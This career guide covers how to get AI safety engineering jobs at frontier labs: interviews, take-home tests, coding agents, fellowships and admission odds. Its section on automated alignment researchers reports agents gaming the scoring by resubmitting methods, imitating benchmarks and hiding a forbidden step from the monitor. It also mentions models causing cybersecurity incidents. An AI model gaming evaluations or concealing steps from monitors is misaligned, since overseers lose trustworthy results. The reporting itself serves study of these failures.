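Google DeepMind's first interview is short and covers a few things that matter to the team. The team designed it to be hard to get better at through practice, and it contains no "leetcode" (timed algorithm puzzles). OpenAI starts with a conversation about the candidate's work and motives, followed by one or more skills tests. Depending on the team, these may be pair programming, a take-home project or a technical exam.

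Anthropic holds its technical interviews over video with live coding tools such as Colab and CodeSignal. Candidates may look things up but should know basic syntax and the standard libraries well enough not to lose time. Alignment candidates do every interview in Python.

#### Final rounds

At Google DeepMind, fairly few candidates reach a remote round of about four interviews, and very few go on to meet individual teams. OpenAI's final round consists of four to six hours of interviews with four to six people over one or two days. OpenAI judges engineers on the design, quality, speed and test coverage of their code, and on how well they explain their thinking.

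An interview coaching firm warns in a guide posted by Harvard FAS Career Services (2025) that OpenAI's coding questions are extremely hard and matter more than research. The firm has some reason to make interviews sound difficult, and its advice dates from April 2025, when coding agents were less capable than they are now. Its tip to use the recruiter's two-sentence description of each interview to decide what to study still seems sound.

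Google DeepMind's process usually takes at least a couple of months. OpenAI's published waiting times add up to about four weeks, not counting the time needed to schedule interviews.

Anthropic gives no feedback on CVs or interviews. Rejected candidates can apply again after 12 months, or sooner if their skills or experience have changed materially. Someone halfway through a project that would strengthen the application should probably finish it before applying.

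### Interviews with coding agents

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team allows coding agents in all its engineering interviews and expects that most candidates who refuse to use them will fail. It cares mainly about how productive someone is with a strong agent, so practising without one would be poor preparation. Candidates still need to understand the code, because they have to divide the problem into parts, notice when the agent has misread it and check the result.

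The Safety Oversight team prefers candidates with three years of experience writing code and running experiments with coding agents. Hardly anyone can meet that literally, because agents that can complete a whole programming task have existed for less than three years. The team presumably wants people who adopted these tools early and use them every day.

Agents are a bigger problem for take-home tests. Anthropic has used one since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make models run faster. Hume reports in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that more than 1,000 candidates have completed it and dozens now work at the company. Candidates have to speed up a working program for a fictional chip, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants*.

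Earlier Claude models beat more than half of the applicants on Anthropic's test, and Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best of them within the two-hour limit. Anthropic has rewritten the test three times. The latest version that The Decoder describes uses unusual constraints, inspired by programming puzzles, so that a model can't rely on familiar solutions. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so that version may not have lasted either.

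Performance engineering is capabilities work, so safety applicants may never see this test, but any employer that sets a take-home task has the same problem. Odd puzzles make it harder for a model to do the candidate's work, but they are less like the job. Letting everyone use an agent keeps the test realistic, but a strong agent may make candidates hard to tell apart unless the task also requires judgment.

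Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The self-reported figure doesn't measure how much time people spent deciding what to build and reviewing the result.

### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents also did some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The agents worked on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

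#### How the agents worked

Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each of the five wrote a short paper proposing a method before seeing any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received its scores and tried again. It could also build on what the other four agents working on the failure had found.

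Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting a hard benchmark. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

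#### Results

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in almost all the Petri audits.

Most of the agents' ideas weren't new. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents made progress by repeatedly refining known methods, and much human research engineering works the same way.

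Anthropic then tried the approach on one of its own models. It gave the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but the comparison is generous because the normal procedure has to prevent many kinds of misbehaviour, and this test measured only the ten that Sonnet was trying to fix.

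#### The human comparison

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

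The humans couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. With that many attempts, some will score well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Anthropic's most striking figures exaggerate the difference between the agents and the humans. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that one person's untested idea closed around two thirds of the gap.

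An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher, but the total costs were closer. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the training chips, while one researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200. Anthropic got about 150 tested ideas from the agents and one untested idea from the researcher.

Chen and colleagues also gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas didn't improve the results, so current agents may not need an experienced researcher to suggest a direction, at least when a good benchmark already exists.

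#### Cheating and other limits

The monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 agent transcripts, or 2.4%. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and others hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these cases, but the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it may have failed to recognise some tricks as cheating.

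The study covers the part of alignment research that is easiest to automate. People had already defined the ten failures and built the benchmarks. Very rare or very new failures have no benchmark for an agent to improve on. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, which could undo them before a model reaches the public.

### Will companies need fewer safety engineers?

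Demand for research engineers could fall because agents can now cheaply do the kind of work in this study. Much of a research engineer's week goes to running a known method, adjusting it and running it again. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had also outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. If one senior engineer can direct agents that do the work of several junior colleagues, a company may stop hiring juniors. The "Staff+" titles at Anthropic are consistent with this but could have other causes.

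The argument that demand for engineers will rise is that companies do more work when each task takes less time. Suppose an experiment used to take an engineer ten hours and now takes two. The company needs fewer engineers only if it runs fewer than five times as many experiments. Anthropic seems to have found plenty of extra work for its agents. The number of code changes that its staff and agents add to shared projects each day grew more than tenfold, according to Anthropic's engineering blog. Its code storage system then became its biggest development bottleneck, and engineers spent five months moving to one they had built.

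Safety also has problems that no benchmark measures yet. After investigating the cybersecurity incidents its models caused, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for that behaviour. Anthropic also found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so heavier use of agents gives safety engineers more to check.

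Hiring hadn't collapsed by summer 2026. In late July, when Claude had been writing most of Anthropic's code for at least two months, one job board listed 407 openings at the company. That total includes sales and office jobs, and Anthropic was growing fast enough that it could keep hiring engineers even if it needed fewer for each project.

For now, the case for a rise looks stronger for engineers who can decide what to measure and recognise a misleading result than for beginners. People have usually learned that judgment by running routine experiments under supervision, which companies can now give to an AI agent.

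## Fellowships, transfers and the odds of getting in

Newcomers can still get supervised research experience through a fellowship. Anthropic and OpenAI each run one, and an independent programme called MATS offers mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows went on to full-time safety jobs at the company. But most applicants don't become fellows, so an average applicant's chance of getting such a job this way is probably closer to 1% or 2%. Engineers can also start at an outside evaluator or a government institute, or join a frontier company in a product job and move to safety later.

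### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic fellows work full-time for four months on a research project with a mentor. Mentors propose the projects, and each fellow chooses one, develops it with their mentor and aims to publish a paper or another public result. Each fellow also gets about $15,000 a month for computing. At the rental price assumed earlier, training a transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would cost less than one month's allowance.

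In July 2026 the stipend was $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in Britain and C$4,300 in Canada. A fellow in the United States would earn about $67,000 over the four months, equivalent to $200,000 a year. This is well below the $350,000 minimum in Anthropic's salary range for permanent alignment engineers, but generous for someone with no experience in the field.

Applicants must be fluent in Python, but they don't need a PhD, published papers or previous work in machine learning. The selection process includes a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, manages the applications. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so they must have or obtain their own right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and must live in that country during the programme.

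Some of the fellows' published projects, such as Petri, have fed directly into Anthropic's own work. One fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. Other fellows studied "subliminal learning". They had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after they carefully filtered the data, but only when both models shared a base model.

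#### Why the reported figures differ

By November 2026 more than 200 people had taken part since early 2025. Anthropic has described their results differently over the year.

| Date | Jobs at Anthropic | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Over 80% produced papers |
| July 2026 | 25–50% received a full-time offer | Over 80% produced papers in one earlier cohort |
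| November 2026 | Over 35% joined to work full-time on safety | Over 65% published work |

The job figures measure different things. Anthropic's January figure counts offers, including any that fellows turned down. The November figure counts only people who accepted and work on safety, and excludes anyone who joined for capabilities work. Both figures fall within the range that Anthropic (2026) gave in July, which probably reflects differences between cohorts.

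The publication figures also cover different groups. Anthropic first attributed the 80% to its "previous cohorts" and later to only one of them. The 65% covers a larger programme, and some recent fellows may still be writing up their work. An unreleased paper might also count towards the 80% but not the 65%. The share of fellows who succeed may have fallen as the programme grew, but these figures aren't enough to show that.

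If nearly all of the 200 had finished by November, about 70 had joined Anthropic's safety staff. Glass.ai counted only 119 safety staff there in March, so the fellowship must be one of the company's main sources of safety researchers and engineers.

#### Tracks outside safety

The programme began as a safety fellowship, but Anthropic has since extended it to other teams. In July 2026 it had five tracks: safety, security, economics and societal impacts, machine-learning systems and performance, and reinforcement learning. The last two are open to people who want to make models faster or more capable. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists nearly the same five for the cohort starting in January 2027, with the economics track now listed as the Anthropic Institute.

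In July, Anthropic used one application portal for all the tracks and considered each candidate for every track by default, though it asked for preferences and planned to separate the applications later. Anyone who wants only safety work should therefore say so on the form, and check the track and likely mentors before accepting a place.

Even the safety track can include work that serves both safety and capabilities. One project from an early cohort trained models on their own answers to questions, without anyone supplying the correct answers. Supporters saw it as a way to supervise models that know more than people do, while a critic saw it as a way to make models more capable.

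### Fellowships linked to OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor, and can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark. It says research ability, technical judgment and execution matter more than particular credentials.

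The fellows don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can't do most of the inside work described earlier, such as checking a monitor against what agents do in real use. OpenAI didn't mention permanent jobs in its announcement. The first cohort hasn't finished, so nobody knows yet how many fellows OpenAI will hire.

OpenAI's safety team also takes people through MATS. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how one applicant got into the team's autumn 2026 stream (MATS's term for a mentor's research group) with no machine-learning experience on their CV and little work experience of any kind, despite doing badly on several parts of the application. This is only one case, and people who get in are more likely to write about it than people who don't, but it shows that OpenAI's mentors don't limit themselves to experienced machine-learning engineers.

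Google DeepMind staff also mentor through MATS. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability there, planned a five-week online trial for about 32 people in autumn 2025. Based on their work in the trial, he would choose about eight of them for a 12-week research period. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda reports that five of his eight fellows in an earlier round had started with minimal experience of his kind of interpretability. MATS does not employ these mentors' fellows on the companies' behalf, so a successful fellow still has to apply for a permanent job.

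### MATS and similar programmes

MATS is a non-profit fellowship that matches researchers with mentors at companies, institutes and other non-profits. Its summer 2026 programme was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Fellows starting in January 2027 will receive a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, with housing, food and travel covered. MATS also covers a J-1 visa, an American visa for exchange visitors. An engineer who can't join Anthropic's fellowship for lack of a work permit could therefore go to MATS first and then apply for a permanent job at Anthropic, which often sponsors visas for those jobs.

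The MATS application starts with a form that takes a few hours, including a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for experimental research then take one or two standard assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. Those who pass apply to particular streams. Mentors may hold interviews or set further tests before ranking the people they want. MATS then matches those rankings with the applicants' own. An earlier rejection doesn't count against anyone, and MATS regularly accepts people who have applied several times.

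#### Where alumni work

MATS reports that 75% of fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In 2025, it reported 80% for those who finished before 2025. The newer figure includes more recent fellows, who have had less time to find a job.

Neither percentage is a placement rate for frontier companies. MATS said in 2025 that more than 200 alumni were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organisations. It did not say how many were at each, so the three frontier companies could account for most of the total or a small part of it. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* adds that about 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, which is good for the field but does not put them on a frontier company's safety team.

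Some alumni at frontier companies don't work on safety. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, based on a 2024 survey, three alumni said they were working on capabilities. Two were at Anthropic, one on its pretraining team and the other on both pretraining and alignment.

The Astra Fellowship, which Constellation runs, lasts five months and pays about $8,000 a month. *Astra Fellowship* reports that 80% of its first cohort found full-time jobs in AI safety, but that includes jobs with any employer, so the figure doesn't show how many joined frontier AI companies.

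### A first job at an evaluator or institute

Engineers at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute do much the same work as a frontier company's own evaluation engineers, often on that company's models, so the company's staff see their work. This experience also helps them meet requirements that a fellowship of a few months may not satisfy. For its frontier risk mitigations job, for example, OpenAI asks for at least two years of safety work.

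Jobs at evaluators are also plentiful compared with those inside the frontier companies. However, nobody seems to have counted how many people move from evaluators to those companies, so this route has no conversion rate to compare with the fellowships'.

Unlike the other routes, this one creates a conflict of interest, because an assessor who hopes to work for the company she is assessing has a reason to go easy on it. She should tell her employer before she applies and stop working on that company's models. Many assessors will prefer to stay where they are, since independent testing is itself a safety career.

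### Moving from a product team

Frontier companies have more openings outside safety than in it. An engineer can take a product job, learn the company's systems, help a safety team with a shared problem and then apply to join that team. Someone who has built data pipelines for a chatbot already knows much of what a Safeguards team needs, and her colleagues can vouch for her work.

But the move depends on the safety team having an opening and on her manager, who may not want to lose her during a launch. She can't infer much from Anthropic's temporary transfer of engineers in spring 2026, because executives ordered it. No company has published how many engineers move to safety at their own request or how long they wait.

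An engineer who is offered a product or capabilities job and hopes to transfer to a safety team should ask, before accepting, how soon staff may apply for internal openings, whether a manager can block a transfer, and who has transferred recently. A recruiter's assurance that people "move around a lot" isn't a good answer to the last question. The transfer may never come through, so she should take the job only if she would be content to spend those years doing it. Someone who believes that faster AI progress is dangerous may reasonably refuse.

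### The odds for an applicant

Anthropic's 35% applies only to people who have already become fellows. An applicant has to get past two decisions, so the chance of a job through the fellowship is

$$P(\text{job}) = P(\text{admitted}) \times P(\text{job} \mid \text{admitted})$$

If Anthropic admitted 3% of applicants, 30 out of 1,000 would become fellows. At a rate of 35%, about ten of those fellows, or about 1% of all applicants, would get safety jobs at Anthropic.

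The 3% is only an assumption, because Anthropic gives no admission rate on its programme page. The nearest official figure is from MATS, which accepts about 4–7% of its applicants. An unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, apparently by MATS staff, gives about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, or 5.5% (MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*). Another fellowship expects to take about 3.5%, according to *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*

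| Route and outcome | Share admitted | Share of those admitted who reach the outcome | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellowship, then a safety job at Anthropic (assumed rate) | 3% | 35% | 1.1% |
| The same, at the MATS admission rate | 4–7% | 35% | 1.4–2.5% |
| MATS, then safety work with any employer | 4–7% | 75% | 3.0–5.3% |

The second row is still a guess, because it combines one programme's admission rate with another's hiring rate. Anthropic's fellowship pays more and is run by a possible future employer, so it may attract more applicants per place than MATS. The last row includes every safety employer, and people may have taken years to get there, so its higher figure doesn't mean a better chance of the same result.

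These rates are also averages, and someone who has published good research has a better chance than someone who has just learned Python. Applying to several programmes helps. Five independent applications with a 5% chance each would give a 23% chance of at least one place, but the real chance is lower because a weakness that puts off one programme will often put off the others.

#### What the hiring rate doesn't show

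Anthropic selects fellows partly for the qualities it wants in employees, so some of them would have been hired without the fellowship. The 35% is therefore not a measure of how much the fellowship raises a person's chance of a job.

Suppose a programme admits 50 people and the company later hires 18 of them. The published figure would be 36%, regardless of how many would have got the job by applying directly. If ten of the 18 would have, the programme made the difference for eight, or 16% of its fellows. If 16 would have, it made the difference for only two, or 4%.

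A fair test of a fellowship's effect would compare people who barely got in with people who barely missed, or admit people at random from finalists the mentors liked equally. Rejected finalists often join other fellowships, so even these tests would compare one programme with whatever people do instead.

Fellowships plausibly help people get jobs. A mentor sees four months of someone's work, which is much better evidence than an interview. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skill, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that it had led to a reference from a mentor. But alumni chose whether to respond, and those who were doing well had more reason to. A stronger CV may also help a fellow get a job ahead of another candidate without increasing the number of jobs.

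### Earlier work that helped people get in

Most of the public evidence describes what programmes say they want. MATS mentors look for papers, blog posts, open-source projects and other substantial research. For its safety track, Anthropic values machine learning experiments, experience with language models and open-source contributions. Applicants to its security track can also point to penetration testing (breaking into systems with permission), bug bounties or CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws (Anthropic). This kind of background can lead directly to a project. Two security-minded fellows built agents that, in a test, found ways to steal $4.6 million from blockchain programs.

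The unsigned MATS analysis is more useful because it links applicants to their outcomes. For experimental research in summer 2026, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Research close to a stream's subject received full credit, and distant research received 60%. The analysis then identified the applicants whom at least one stream wanted, a larger group than those who got offers.

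Mentors in interpretability streams put the most weight on mathematics and relevant research, while those in AI control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills. That is encouraging for engineers who have run large systems but never published. Machine-learning engineering, which made up half of the technical score, added nothing to the predictions across all streams, perhaps because most applicants who reached the mentors already had enough of it.

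Good code could make up for a weaker CV. The programme sent 14 people on to the mentors because of their coding test, and streams wanted five of them, compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the usual way. The groups are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Having done more kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and programmes, barely predicted whether an applicant to MATS would succeed. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* measured how often each predictor would rank a successful applicant above an unsuccessful one, where guessing would score 50%. The number of kinds of earlier safety activity scored 52.5%, while an exercise in which applicants ranked the risks of AI scored 64.6%. Streams wanted 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose answers best matched the programme's own ranking, and 3.8% of the fifth whose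 answers matched it least. The exercise may measure understanding of the field, or only agreement with the people who run MATS.

Applications only partly predict how well fellows do. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* looked at three earlier cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. The contents of fellows' applications, together with their test and review scores, explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' later ratings. Many rejected applicants would probably have done as well as some who got in, which is a good reason to apply again.

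None of this distinguishes replications from other projects. But an engineer who reproduces a published result, tests it on another open model and releases the code has done research, contributed to open source and gained something specific to discuss in an interview. If she picks a paper by a mentor she hopes to work with, the project would also be directly relevant to that mentor's stream.
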